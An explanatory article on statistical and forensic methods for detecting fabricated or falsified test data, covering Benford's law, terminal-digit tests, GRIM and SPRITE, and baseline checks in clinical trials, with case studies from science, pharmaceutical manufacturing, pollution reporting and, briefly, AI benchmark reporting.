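# Statistical and forensic detection of fabricated or manipulated test data

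## What counts as fabricated test data, and why does it leave traces?

Forensic data analysis means checking reported test results, and the records behind them, for signs that the tests did not take place as described. Regulators, universities, journals and sports authorities do this because they act on measurements that other people made. Those people often have a stake in the outcome. For example, a manufacturer wants its batch released, and a scientist wants an effect that a journal will publish. Whoever relies on the results usually sees only a table of numbers and a signature.

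### One result, four histories

Suppose a laboratory must show that tablets labelled 10 mg contain between 9.5 and 10.5 mg of the drug. An analyst dissolves a tablet and runs the solution through a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and draws a peak for each. The area under the drug's peak gives the amount. The regulator receives a certificate listing 9.8 mg, which is a pass. The laboratory could have produced that number in very different ways.

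Fabrication means reporting data from a test that nobody performed. For example, an analyst who never ran the sample might record a result of 9.8 because it looked right.

Falsification means altering, replacing or selectively omitting data from a test that did take place. For example, an analyst tests a tablet, obtains 8.9 mg, and redraws the baseline under the peak until the software computes 9.8 mg. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug manufacturing records, notes that chromatography software may let a user move the baseline and reprocess the data so that peaks look larger or smaller. Analysts also have legitimate reasons to do this, which is partly why this kind of falsification is hard to detect.

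In selective reporting, every reported number is genuine, but other results are left out. For example, an analyst tests three tablets, gets 8.9, 8.7 and 9.8, and reports only the last. When a laboratory repeats a test until it passes and discards the failures without a scientific reason, inspectors call it testing into compliance. Selective reporting of this kind is a form of falsification. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services' regulation for the biomedical research it funds, counts omitting results as falsification if it makes the research record inaccurate. Leaving out a result can also be legitimate, for instance if the flask was cracked. The FDA accepts this only if the laboratory documents a scientifically sound justification and keeps the original result in the batch record, along with the investigation that led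 to its exclusion.

The last case is honest error, where the chromatograph gave 8.9 and the analyst accidentally copied it on to the certificate as 9.8. The HHS rule expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct, even though the analyst's good faith doesn't help a patient who takes the weak tablet.

The dishonest versions all occur in practice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) summarised the warning letters on data integrity that the FDA had sent to manufacturers since 2014. The letters cited unreported failing results, discarded results, tests repeated until a sample passed, and batch records of activities that never took place.

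Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards whether a researcher left out data or invented it. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical methods for finding invented data in psychology, describe the case of Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. He admitted leaving out data to reach a statistically significant result. When the university's committee tried to establish whether he had also invented some, he said the data had been lost along with a home computer.

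### The parts of an AI evaluation

Tests of artificial intelligence have the same structure but use different terms. The model being tested is a trained program that takes in text or other material and produces output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score models, such as 500 programming problems. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. A transcript is the full record of what the model received and produced during one task. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, so 310 out of 500 is 62%. Transcripts, settings, logs and scores together form the evaluation record. Because most models choose their words partly by chance, a second run of the same test may well give 60% or 63%. The same four histories are possible here too. A developer could invent the 62%, edit the transcripts of failed tasks, run the benchmark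 five times and publish the best run, or use a faulty answer key without knowing it.

### Three sources of traces

**People are bad at imitating chance.** Real measurements vary randomly, so anyone who fabricates them has to invent that variation. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* notes that about one in ten random digits should repeat the one before it when there are ten to choose from, yet people strongly avoid such repeats. In *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, Angelike and Musch (2025) measured how predictable such habits make people. They used sequences from 830 people who had each tried to produce 200 random digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds. Their model of each person's habits accounted for repeats of the last digit, distance from the last digit, and how long each digit had been absent. It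 predicted the next digit correctly 26.48% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing and 14.09% for an earlier model that considered only the preceding digit. Angelike and Musch attribute most of the improvement to tracking how long each digit had been absent, because people feel that an absent digit is due and so cycle through the whole set too fast.

A forger does not have to produce numbers at a fixed pace, and can copy real data or use a computer to generate random numbers. Separate experiments must test how far these habits carry over to invented measurements. Besides plausible digits, a forger must also reproduce the relationships between variables, such as the correlation between depression and anxiety scores. Crone and Green point out that fabricators may overlook such associations or find them hard to reproduce.

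**Results must obey arithmetic, physics and the capacity of staff and machines.** Ten whole-number scores cannot average 3.47, because dividing a whole number by ten leaves at most one decimal place. If a chromatograph run takes 20 minutes, one instrument can complete at most 72 runs in a day, so a report of 100 needs an explanation. Clinical trials have similar limits. The programs described in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) check, among other things, for dates that fall on weekends and holidays. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an antibiotic study, considered fabrication the highest risk to data quality and searched for centres that had recruited very many patients, enrolled several on one day, or recorded the same pattern of follow-up visits for successive patients. An impossible mean is wrong whatever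 its cause, but an implausible workload is weaker evidence, because a large clinic with a good nurse may really enrol four patients in a day.

**The systems that store test data also record how the data were made.** Raw data are the first record of a measurement, before any processing or selection. In the tablet example, they are the signal that the chromatograph's detector wrote to disk. Metadata are data about a record, such as who made it, when, and with which settings. The FDA gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without the unit "mg". An audit trail is the computer system's time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. For a chromatograph run, the FDA expects the audit trail to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to turn the peak into a number, and the details of any reprocessing.

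These records let an inspector tell which of the four histories lies behind the 9.8 mg result. If the result was fabricated, there is no run. If it was falsified, there is a run, followed by a log entry showing that somebody reprocessed it with new settings. If it was selectively reported, the disk still holds two runs that appear in no report. If it was an honest slip, the instrument file shows 8.9 and the certificate shows 9.8.

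This works only where users cannot switch off the log or edit the files, and often they can. The FDA has cited disabled audit trails in its warning letters. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* relays a warning from the researchers Dubiner and Arbel-Groissman that microscopes, plate readers and other common devices output their results as spreadsheets or images, which users can alter without detection. According to Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, clinical trials under government regulation routinely keep audit trails and secure copies of the raw data, while most academic research appears to do neither. An investigator may therefore find a log at a drug factory but have only the numbers from a university study.

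### What a statistical check measures

To judge whether a pattern is odd, an investigator needs a null model, which is a statement of how honest data would vary. For the last recorded digits in a column of 200 readings, a simple null model is that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely and none depends on the one before. About 20 of the 199 neighbouring pairs should then match. The p-value is the probability, if the null model holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the investigator counts only 8 matches, the p-value is about 0.0015, meaning that roughly one honest column in 670 would have so few.

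That figure describes what the null model would produce, not the probability that the column is genuine. The null model may be wrong for innocent reasons. For example, some data loggers store a new reading only when the value changes, so they would record fewer repeats even if nobody had fabricated any data.

The same problem arises in clinical trials. The first table of a trial report usually compares the treatment groups before treatment began. Groups that match too closely or too poorly for chance arouse suspicion. But a patient's weight, blood pressure and blood sugar tend to be correlated, so chance alone can shift several rows of the table together. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, showed that without information about these correlations it is extremely difficult to prove that a table is inconsistent with chance. They offer their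 own diagnostic as a trigger for further investigation.

Three more quantities help describe how a check performs over many datasets. Sensitivity is the share of false datasets that the check flags. Specificity is the share of honest datasets that it leaves unflagged. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a dataset raises specificity but lowers sensitivity. The base rate is the share of all submitted datasets that are false. By Bayes' rule, when the base rate is low, most of the datasets that a good check flags can still be honest.

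Nobody knows the base rate of fabrication well. Crone and Green cite one review in which journals had retracted 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct, and another, of anonymous surveys, in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct at least once. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined the individual patient data of 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they count different things (retracted articles, scientists who admit misconduct, and trials examined by editors), but a base rate from one setting is a poor guide to another. The review that reports the *Anaesthesia* audit also cautions that fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible and trigger no automatic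 flag, so a clean result does not prove that the data are genuine.

### A reason to investigate

A screening signal is a reason to look further, but Crone and Green are right to insist that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that misconduct occurred. Rounding habits or a coarse instrument scale can produce uneven digits in genuine data. Popular accounts sometimes treat such signals as proof. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, an online guide for researchers, wrongly states that numbers whose digits are not uniformly distributed are falsified.

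A finding of misconduct under the HHS rule requires more than an anomaly in the data. There must be a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where recklessness means indifference to a known risk of false data. A preponderance of the evidence must also support the allegation, which means that it is more likely true than not. An inquiry decides only whether an allegation deserves an investigation, and the rule forbids any finding of misconduct at that stage. A count of digits may show that a column is strange, but it provides little evidence about the state of mind of the person who typed it and often does not identify that person.

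Kennedy emphasizes this last point, and adds that someone who searches a dataset after the fact has so much freedom in what to look for that enough searching will turn up a rare-looking pattern even in genuine data. He worries about combining such flexible evidence with a standard of proof well below what scientists usually require for a hypothesis. The US government chose that standard deliberately, because it judged that the public has even more at stake than the accused researcher. Whatever one thinks of the standard, Kennedy seems right that statistics after the fact may justify opening an investigation, but that a convincing finding needs evidence of another kind.

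Under the HHS rule, institutions must secure records, whenever possible, before or when they notify the accused. The rule treats deliberately destroying records after such notice, or refusing to hand over records the accused claims to have, as evidence of misconduct. Some defend early notice because it lets an honest researcher explain a mistake before the matter grows, but it also gives a dishonest one time to conceal evidence. Kennedy sees no good solution to this dilemma.

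### Who raises the alarm

Many cases began with a person's report rather than statistical analysis. Kennedy, drawing on earlier reviews, says that first allegations most often come from whistleblowers close to the research. The Embassy of Good Science's *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, a summary of a 2012 paper by Stroebe and colleagues, likewise says that most frauds come to light through people with inside information. Stroebe and colleagues used a convenience sample of known cases, so their result describes only detected frauds.

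Insiders often find their evidence in patterns in the data. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, gave his students and collaborators data he claimed to have collected himself. Three young researchers noticed many duplicated rows, among other anomalies, and went to the head of their department. The universities where he had worked then investigated and found that he had fabricated data for 55 of his publications and for ten students' doctoral theses.

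In Smeesters's case, by contrast, the suspicion came from Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist with no part in the research, who thought the published results fitted the hypotheses too closely. He ran simulations and found that ordinary sampling was very unlikely to have produced such data. National Geographic's *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times* highlighted his outsider role at the time, because insiders had exposed psychology's three big earlier cases. Kennedy observes that allegations from outside analysts are becoming more frequent. For clinical trials, George and Buyse (2015) argue in *Data fraud in clinical trials* that routine statistical monitoring from a central office can detect potential fraud that site visits miss.

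Crone and Green note that many detection methods were developed around cases where someone already suspected fabrication because the effects were too large or the data too clean. The methods may work less well on fabricated data that nobody has questioned.

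## Can the digits of a number show that it was invented?

Digit tests compare how often each digit appears in a set of reported numbers with how often it should appear in honest data. The expected frequencies depend on the digit's position. First digits account for most of a number's size, and in many kinds of data low ones are much more common than high ones. Last digits carry almost no information, and in many measurements all ten should appear about equally often.

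### First digits

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the first pages of logarithm tables were more worn than later ones, as Lee and Judge (2008) recount in *Identifying falsified clinical data*. He inferred that the numbers people meet in practice begin with 1 more often than with 9. The physicist Frank Benford found the same pattern in 1938 in more than 20,000 numbers from 20 different sources. Under Benford's law, the probability that the first digit is d is

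P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 12.5% for 3, falling to 4.6% for 9.

The formula comes from the logarithmic scale. Any positive number can be written as M × 10^k, where M is at least 1 and less than 10, so 4,700 is 4.7 × 10^3. The first digit is d when M is at least d and less than d + 1. On a logarithmic scale, every factor of ten takes up the same length. Within each one, numbers starting with d fill the stretch from log10(d) to log10(d + 1), which is log10(1 + 1/d) of that length. So the law holds if the logarithm of M is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

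Quantities that range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), such as the populations of US counties, come close to meeting this condition. The values may be denser in some parts of the scale than in others, but a digit that is too common within one factor of ten tends to be too rare in the next, so the total evens out. Dümbgen and Leuenberger (2007), in *Explicit Bounds for the Approximation Error in Benford's Law*, calculated a limit on the error when the logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of the values lie within a factor of ten of the median. In that case, the probability of each first digit differs from Benford's figure by less than one part in five million.

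A wide range does not guarantee that data will follow Benford's law. If a lottery numbers its tickets from 1 to 999,999, each first digit is equally common, even though the numbers span six orders of magnitude. A very wide range is not strictly necessary either. In *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law*, Hill (2020) proved that a particular distribution between 100 and 1,000 follows the law exactly. This corrected the claim, repeated by Reuters and others after the 2020 US presidential election, that the data must span several orders of magnitude. Data spread smoothly over a wide range are still the most likely to fit, but an investigator needs a reason to expect the law to hold for the particular data being tested.

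For many test results, there is no reason to expect Benford's law to hold. *A concise proof of Benford's law* (2024) lists telephone numbers, heights, weights and artificially truncated data among the exceptions. Bounded scores are also an exception. If most models score between 50% and 89% on a benchmark, most scores will begin with 5, 6, 7 or 8. The 10 mg tablets from the previous section must contain between 9.5 and 10.5 mg, so every passing result, real or invented, begins with 9 or 1.

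### Last digits

The terminal-digit test can work on such narrow data if the instrument reads finely enough. When a machine counts about 4,000 cells in each sample, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about 60. The last digit runs through 0 to 9 several times within that range, so all ten digits are about equally likely. Dlugosz and Müller-Funk (2009), in *The value of the last digit*, proved that last digits are approximately uniform for a broad class of continuous distributions.

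Investigators usually calculate chi-square to measure how far a column departs from uniformity. For each digit, they take the difference between the observed and expected counts, square it, and divide by the expected count. Then they add the ten results.

Suppose a laboratory reports 200 readings. Each digit should appear about 20 times, but 0 and 5 appear only 10 times each, and the other eight appear 22.5 times on average. The digits 0 and 5 each contribute (10 − 20)²/20 = 5. Treating the others as exactly 22.5, each contributes (22.5 − 20)²/20 = 0.3125. The total is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. With ten digits there are 9 degrees of freedom, because nine of the counts determine the tenth. The 5% cut-off is 16.92, which one honest column in twenty would exceed. Nearly one in five would reach 12.5, so this column passes even though 0 and 5 appear half as often as they should.

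If the laboratory reports 400 readings with the same proportions, the expected count for each digit is 40, and chi-square is 2 × (20²/40) + 8 × (5²/40) = 25. Only about three in a thousand columns of genuine readings would give a value that high. When the proportions stay the same, chi-square doubles as the number of readings doubles, so a short column can pass the test despite large distortions.

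A very long column can fail the chi-square test because of tiny departures from equal digit frequencies. In 20,000 genuine readings, a slight rounding habit might raise the share of zeros from 10% to 11% and lower the share of fives to 9%. Chi-square would be 40, far more extreme than in the forged column. An investigator should therefore look at the size and shape of the departure as well as the p-value.

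### Honest causes of uneven digits

Rounding is the most obvious innocent cause of uneven final digits. A nurse who reads blood pressure from a dial may round to the nearest 5 or 10, which produces too many zeros and fives. A coarse instrument can have the same effect. For example, a balance that moves in steps of 0.5 g can only show readings ending in 0 or 5.

Software can leave less familiar patterns. *Terminal Digits and the Examination of Questioned Data* (2002), by the statistician James Mosimann and colleagues, notes the convention of rounding halves to the nearest even number. Suppose a scale reads in steps of 0.5 kg and the software uses this convention to round each weight to a whole kilogram. Then 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 all become 2, while only 3.0 becomes 3. Even digits will appear three times as often as odd ones, although every weight is genuine.

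*Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (Pitt and Hill, 2013) describes three ways to check whether genuine data should have uniform digits. An analyst can derive the expected digit distribution from a probability model of the experiment, simulate the experiment, or examine undisputed data from the same procedure. The third seems the most persuasive, because real data include rounding habits and instrument quirks that a model may leave out. Accused researchers do contest the digit distribution expected of genuine data, and an appeals panel rejected digit evidence in the case of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari.

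### What people do when they invent digits

Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked people to invent three-digit lottery numbers and to make the digits as random as they could. Among the 8,280 digits they produced, 1 was the most common, followed in order by 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. Many subjects failed to produce a uniform distribution. Subjects did best in the leftmost place, but those who succeeded in one place were no more likely to succeed in another.

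The subjects' digit preferences were not strongly correlated, so there is no single digit that forgers can be expected to favor. The experiment was easier than real fabrication in one respect, because the subjects knew that randomness was the goal. Mosimann and colleagues argue that a forger concentrates on the leftmost digits, which must give the number a plausible size, and pays little attention to the rightmost.

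The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded biomedical research, has used this idea. *Promoting Integrity in Research*, a page on its work, describes a case in which investigators compared a column of unsupported figures with supported columns. The last digits of the unsupported column differed significantly from a uniform distribution, and those of the supported columns did not. The journal article was retracted, and the government recovered over $1 million from two universities in a related settlement. This comparison is better evidence than a chi-square value alone because the supported columns came from the same paper.

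A forger who knows about the test may be able to beat it. In *Can People Behave "Randomly?"*, Neuringer (1986) had students try to type random sequences of two numbers on a computer. At first, every student's sequence differed significantly from random. After the students received feedback from five or ten statistical measures, those measures could no longer distinguish their sequences from computer-generated ones. But typing two numbers is much simpler than inventing a set of measurements.

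### One laboratory's triplicate counts

Pitt and Hill had unusually good material for comparison. One of them belonged to a radiation biology laboratory where a research teaching specialist's data had raised concerns. They obtained notebooks from his experiments and those of nine colleagues who had used the same or similar procedures, along with smaller sets of data from three outside laboratories. The experimenters had counted cells with a Coulter counter, a machine that counts particles as they pass through a narrow opening, and copied the number from its display by hand. They had also grown surviving cells into colonies and counted the colonies by eye. They made each count three times, and for the colonies the mean of the three was the result that mattered.

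This suggested a test that doesn't depend on last digits. Someone who wants a mean of 70 can write down 70, then add and subtract roughly equal amounts to get 62 and 78. A triple made this way contains its own mean. Genuine triples sometimes do too, so Pitt and Hill calculated how often, modelling the three counts as independent draws from one Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The probability that a triple contains its own rounded mean peaks at about 40%, when the expected count is around 3, and falls below 14% when the expected count is 100. They added up these probabilities over all the triples in each group to get the expected number of triples containing their own mean.

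| Check | Specialist | Nine colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits of Coulter counts, chi-square (5% cut-off 16.92) | 456.4 | 16.0 |
| Last digits of colony counts, chi-square (5% cut-off 16.92) | 200.7 | 1.65 |
| Coulter counts whose last two digits match (10% expected) | 636 of 5,155 (12.3%) | 291 of 2,942 (9.9%) |
| Colony triples containing their own mean | 690 of 1,343 (220 expected) | 109 of 572 (108 expected) |
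| Coulter triples containing their own mean | 173 of 1,717 (98 expected) | 36 of 929 (40 expected) |

The specialist had recorded more numbers than his colleagues, which inflates chi-square, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. If he had recorded only 2,942 Coulter counts, as his colleagues did, with the same digit proportions, his chi-square would still have been about 260. Rounding is also a poor explanation, because his Coulter counts ended too often in 1, 2, 5 and 9, and slightly too rarely in 0.

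The colony triples are the strongest evidence because they match a specific way of steering an experiment towards a chosen mean. The colleagues' totals also agree closely with the model, which suggests that the model suits this kind of experiment. Pitt and Hill concluded that the specialist's data were not genuine. However, one of them came from the laboratory where the suspicion arose, and few of the colleagues' experiments took place at the same time as the specialist's. Still, any innocent explanation would have to account for several different anomalies that appeared in his data and in none of his colleagues' data.

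The table also shows why a single figure can mislead. The colleagues' colony counts, which Pitt and Hill treated as genuine, have a chi-square of only 1.65. Chance would produce digits this evenly distributed in only about one in 250 honest sets.

### Why invented first digits often pass

First-digit tests have worked less well on scientific data. Diekmann (2007), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, studied regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes when another variable rises by one unit. In published coefficients, the first and second digits roughly followed Benford's law, or at least higher digits were steadily less common. When he asked people to invent coefficients, the first digits showed a similar decline, so a first-digit test could easily miss the fabrication. Their second, third and fourth digits fitted the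 law less well, and Diekmann recommended concentrating on these when checking data.

This fits Mosimann's argument that forgers take most care over the leftmost digits, but it doesn't always hold. Lee and Judge compared genuine and falsified versions of insulin data from Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont researcher who pleaded guilty to fabricating federally funded research. Each version had about 140 observations of how insulin levels changed over six years. For first digits, they reported a chi-square of 4.84 for the genuine data and 17.81 for the falsified data, against a cut-off of 15.51 (8 degrees of freedom). The digit shares they printed give larger values, about 10 and 46, but these fall on the same sides of the cut-off. Second digits did not separate the two versions. In this one dataset, first digits were therefore more useful than second digits, the reverse of what Diekmann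 found.

Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, doubted that the law could separate manipulated estimates from honest ones, and asked for more work on how often the test flags honest estimates and how often it misses manipulated ones. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (2023) nevertheless recommends it to reviewers, journals and universities for examining suspect work, and applies it to data from two retracted articles on animal personality. Measuring the test's error rates requires blind trials on data whose origin the organisers know, rather than examples that were already under suspicion.

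### Pollution reports

Environmental regulators rely heavily on emissions figures that factories report themselves, and these figures vary enough in size that they could plausibly follow Benford's law. In *Detecting Evidence of Non-Compliance in Self-Reported Pollution Emissions Data*, Dumas and Devine (2000) proposed using the digit tests that accounting firms were adopting, and tried several on air pollution data from North Carolina.

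Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports of their own air emissions with concentrations measured independently by the Environmental Protection Agency's monitors. The reports came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of toxic chemical releases. The monitors did not always show the large drops in emissions that plants had reported. Marchi and Hamilton also used the monitor data to decide which chemicals suited a digit test. If first digits became steadily less common from 1 to 9 in a chemical's measured concentrations, they expected a similar pattern in its reported emissions. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid did not show this pattern.

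They concluded that plants were not estimating their emissions of these two chemicals accurately. The inaccuracy could come from crude estimation methods or deceit, and weather and other sources of pollution also affect monitor readings. But comparing the reports with those readings provides evidence about the size of emissions, which digits alone cannot provide. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later used Benford's law to look for changes in lead reports around a new federal rule in 2001, and found an improvement.

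In *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment*, Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017) examined three years of self-reported discharges from wastewater treatment plants in one US state. They concluded that Benford's law alone may be unreliable for judging a single pollutant at a single plant, but could help regulators decide which types of plant and pollutant to inspect first.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) treats a close fit to Benford's Law as validation of the reports. It pools total releases from 7,684 sites and finds that the shares of the nine first digits differ from those Benford's Law predicts by about a third of a percentage point on average. It reasonably sets aside the chi-square test as too sensitive for so many records. But the close fit does not validate the reports, because pooling thousands of sites can hide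 false reports from a few of them, or for one chemical such as lead.

There is also a mathematical reason why a good fit cannot show that the reported amounts are correct. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) sets out the theorem that data following the law still follow it after multiplication by any positive constant. The law therefore works equally well in pounds and kilograms, and if every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would fit just as well.

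## When is a reported result impossible or too regular to be true?

Published studies often report only how many people took part, their average score, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. Occasionally no set of measurements could have produced the reported figures. In other cases the figures are possible but resemble each other more closely than figures from genuine samples would.

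### Impossible averages

Ten whole-number scores cannot average 3.47, because their mean must be a multiple of 0.1. The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) applies the same arithmetic to samples of other sizes. If 25 whole-number answers on a scale from 1 to 7 add up to 86, the mean is 3.44, and if they add up to 87, it is 3.48, so no set of 25 answers can have a mean of 3.47. For the same reason, an AI model cannot score 62.3% on 500 pass-or-fail tasks.

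The mean of 25 answers can end in only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals (.00, .04, .08 and so on). A forger who picks a two-decimal mean without checking therefore has a 75% chance of picking an impossible one. With 80 answers the chance is 20%, and with 100 or more it is zero, so the test suits small studies.

A genuine mean can fail the test if the investigator has the wrong number of answers. For example, if six of the 25 people skipped the question, a total of 66 from the other 19 gives 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three questions, the mean comes from 75 answers, and 260 divided by 75 also rounds to 3.47.

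*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied the method to 260 recent psychology articles, of which 71 contained suitable data. About half of these (36) had at least one inconsistent mean, and 16 had several. Most of the failures probably came from typing mistakes, unreported missing answers and similar slips, because fabrication on that scale is unlikely. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets.

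A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations (SDs). If ten whole numbers have a mean of exactly 3, their differences from 3 are whole numbers that add up to zero, so the squares of those differences add up to an even number. Dividing that sum by nine and taking the square root gives the SD. A sum of 8 gives an SD of 0.94 and the next possible sum, 10, gives 1.05, so an SD of 1.00 is impossible.

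### Rebuilding the data behind an average

GRIM and GRIMMER do not account for the limits of the scale. If nobody can answer higher than 5, a mean of 4.9 allows only a small SD. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) describes SPRITE, a program that takes these limits into account. The user enters the mean, the SD, the number of values, and the minimum and maximum allowed. SPRITE first generates a random set of values with the right mean. It then picks pairs of values and raises one while lowering the other, which keeps the mean unchanged but moves the SD towards its target. When the SD matches, the program has found one dataset that could have produced the reported figures. Further runs produce others, and together they show what shape the original data could have had.

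Heathers and colleagues applied SPRITE to papers by the food psychologist Brian Wansink. In one study, 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9. An SD that large requires some children to take very many carrots. They raised the maximum per child one carrot at a time and found the first solution at 41. A maximum of 40 is enough: twenty children take 40 carrots each, three take 36, 33 and 4, and the other 22 take none. A less lopsided spread requires some children to take even more.

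This was absurd for whole carrots. A later correction explained that the children had taken matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a carrot, which makes such numbers believable. But the correction also changed every mean in the table and gave the children's ages as 3 to 5 rather than 8 to 11. The journal eventually retracted the paper, citing a problem with its "funding attribution". SPRITE had correctly detected a problem in the report but could not identify its cause.

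Another of Wansink's papers reports two figures that cannot both be right. It gives men's average rating of steak or beef as a comfort food as 3.2 on a five-point scale, but also says that 77% of men rated it 4 or 5. The mean would be lowest if all of those men chose 4 and all the others chose 1. Even then, and even if the 77% was rounded up from 76.5%, the mean would be 3.295, which is too high to report as 3.2.

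SPRITE searches at random, so its failure to find a dataset doesn't prove that none exists. The program CORVIDS can prove this because it finds every possible solution, but its running time grows exponentially with the sample size. Newer software, *unsum* (Jung, 2025), also reconstructs all the datasets consistent with the reported statistics.

### Groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance assigns patients to the treatment or comparison group, so the groups should be similar but not identical before treatment begins. Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, screened 5,087 randomised trials by calculating how probable their baseline differences were, given the standard deviations and number of patients in each group.

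Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, and the SD of their ages is 10 years. The groups' average ages will differ by chance, typically by about 2 years (the standard error, √(10²/50 + 10²/50)). The paper reports averages of 61.2 and 61.3. Chance would produce a gap of 0.1 years or less only about 4% of the time, so the usual p-value for a difference between the groups is 0.96.

The analyst then repeats this for weight, blood pressure and every other baseline variable. If participants were assigned to groups at random, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean that the groups are more alike than chance would explain, and too many near 0 mean that they are more different.

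Finally, the analyst combines the p-values into one figure for the trial. A standard method is to convert each p-value to a position on the bell curve, add the positions, and divide by the square root of the number of variables. A single p-value of 0.96 is unremarkable, but if five independent variables all have p-values of 0.96, honest randomisation would produce a combined result at least as high only about once in 22,000 trials.

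The trials Carlisle screened came from eight journals. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that the method identified 98 studies, of which journals had already retracted only 16. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, retracted trials were more likely than others to have extreme baseline data, so the method does pick up something real. The other 82 studies are hard to interpret. Piraino (2017), in *Issues in the statistical detection of data fabrication and data errors*, a reanalysis of the screen, notes that many false findings may escape retraction because nobody has scrutinised them. Some of the 82 may also have innocent explanations. Carlisle later used baseline data to look for false trials among submissions to *Anaesthesia* (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020).

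### Innocent explanations

**Rounding.** If the paper in the example reports average ages in whole years, both groups may be listed as 61. The difference then appears to be zero, although the true averages could be almost a year apart. An analyst can allow for this by simulating many trials and rounding the simulated results in the same way.

**Correlated variables.** The figure of 1 in 22,000 assumes that the five variables are independent. If they are so closely correlated that they amount to a single variable, the evidence is only as strong as one result with a probability of 1 in 25. Proschan and Shaw's warning about correlated baseline data applies fully to a single trial, because its published table rarely reports the correlations. With many trials by the same researcher, an analyst can see whether the groups are repeatedly too alike.

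Formulas based on the bell curve can give misleading p-values when data are skewed and groups are small. Hospital stays are often skewed, since most patients may leave within days while a few stay for months. The problem shrinks as groups grow, because averages of many skewed values approach a bell curve. With raw data, an analyst can avoid assuming a bell curve by drawing simulated samples from the actual measurements.

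**Misreported standard errors.** The standard error of a group's average is its SD divided by the square root of the number of patients. For 50 patients with an SD of 10 years, it is 1.4 years. Authors sometimes report this smaller figure as the SD. Suppose two such groups have average ages of 61.2 and 63.2, an ordinary gap equal to one standard error of the difference. If 1.4 is mistaken for the SD, the gap appears to be about seven standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a billion trials. A careful reader would notice that 1.4 years is implausibly small for the SD of 50 patients' ages, but a program that screens thousands of papers may not.

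Trial design can also make groups more alike than simple chance would. For example, randomising men and women separately produces groups that match more closely on sex. *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2017) quoted a speaker who warned that full investigation might trace some of the flagged data to misinterpretation, statistical error or simple mistakes, but who thought it likely, given earlier studies, that some of the data had been deliberately falsified.

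### A diet trial and a drug trial

The case for fabrication is stronger when an investigator has individual patients' data and an unsuspected trial for comparison. In one case, referees for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, noticed that the p-values in a report on a diet for heart patients did not fit its means, SDs and sample sizes. The journal asked for the original data, and the report's first author sent handwritten sheets covering 831 patients. *Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues, 2005) compared these with data on 838 patients from a large trial of drugs for high blood pressure.

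They looked only at baseline data, since the diet or the drug could have caused later differences. In the diet trial, the two groups' variances (the squares of their SDs) differed significantly for 16 of the 22 available variables, and their means for 10. Chance should produce about one significant difference in 20 comparisons. In the drug trial, neither the variances nor the means differed significantly for any of the five available variables.

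Height is the most striking example. The diet trial's two groups had almost the same average height, 165.1 cm and 165.3 cm, but their standard deviations were 6.9 cm and 3.9 cm. In the drug trial, the standard deviations were 9.2 cm and 9.1 cm. A few mistyped heights are unlikely to explain the diet trial's difference, because the shortest patients in its two groups were almost the same height, as were the tallest.

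Al-Marzouki and colleagues considered whether the measurements might be genuine but someone had interfered with the randomisation. A doctor who steered sicker patients into one group would shift the averages of characteristics that are easy to see, and related variables would shift together. Such steering would not explain why the groups had the same average height but such different variances, or why different measures of cholesterol showed entirely different patterns.

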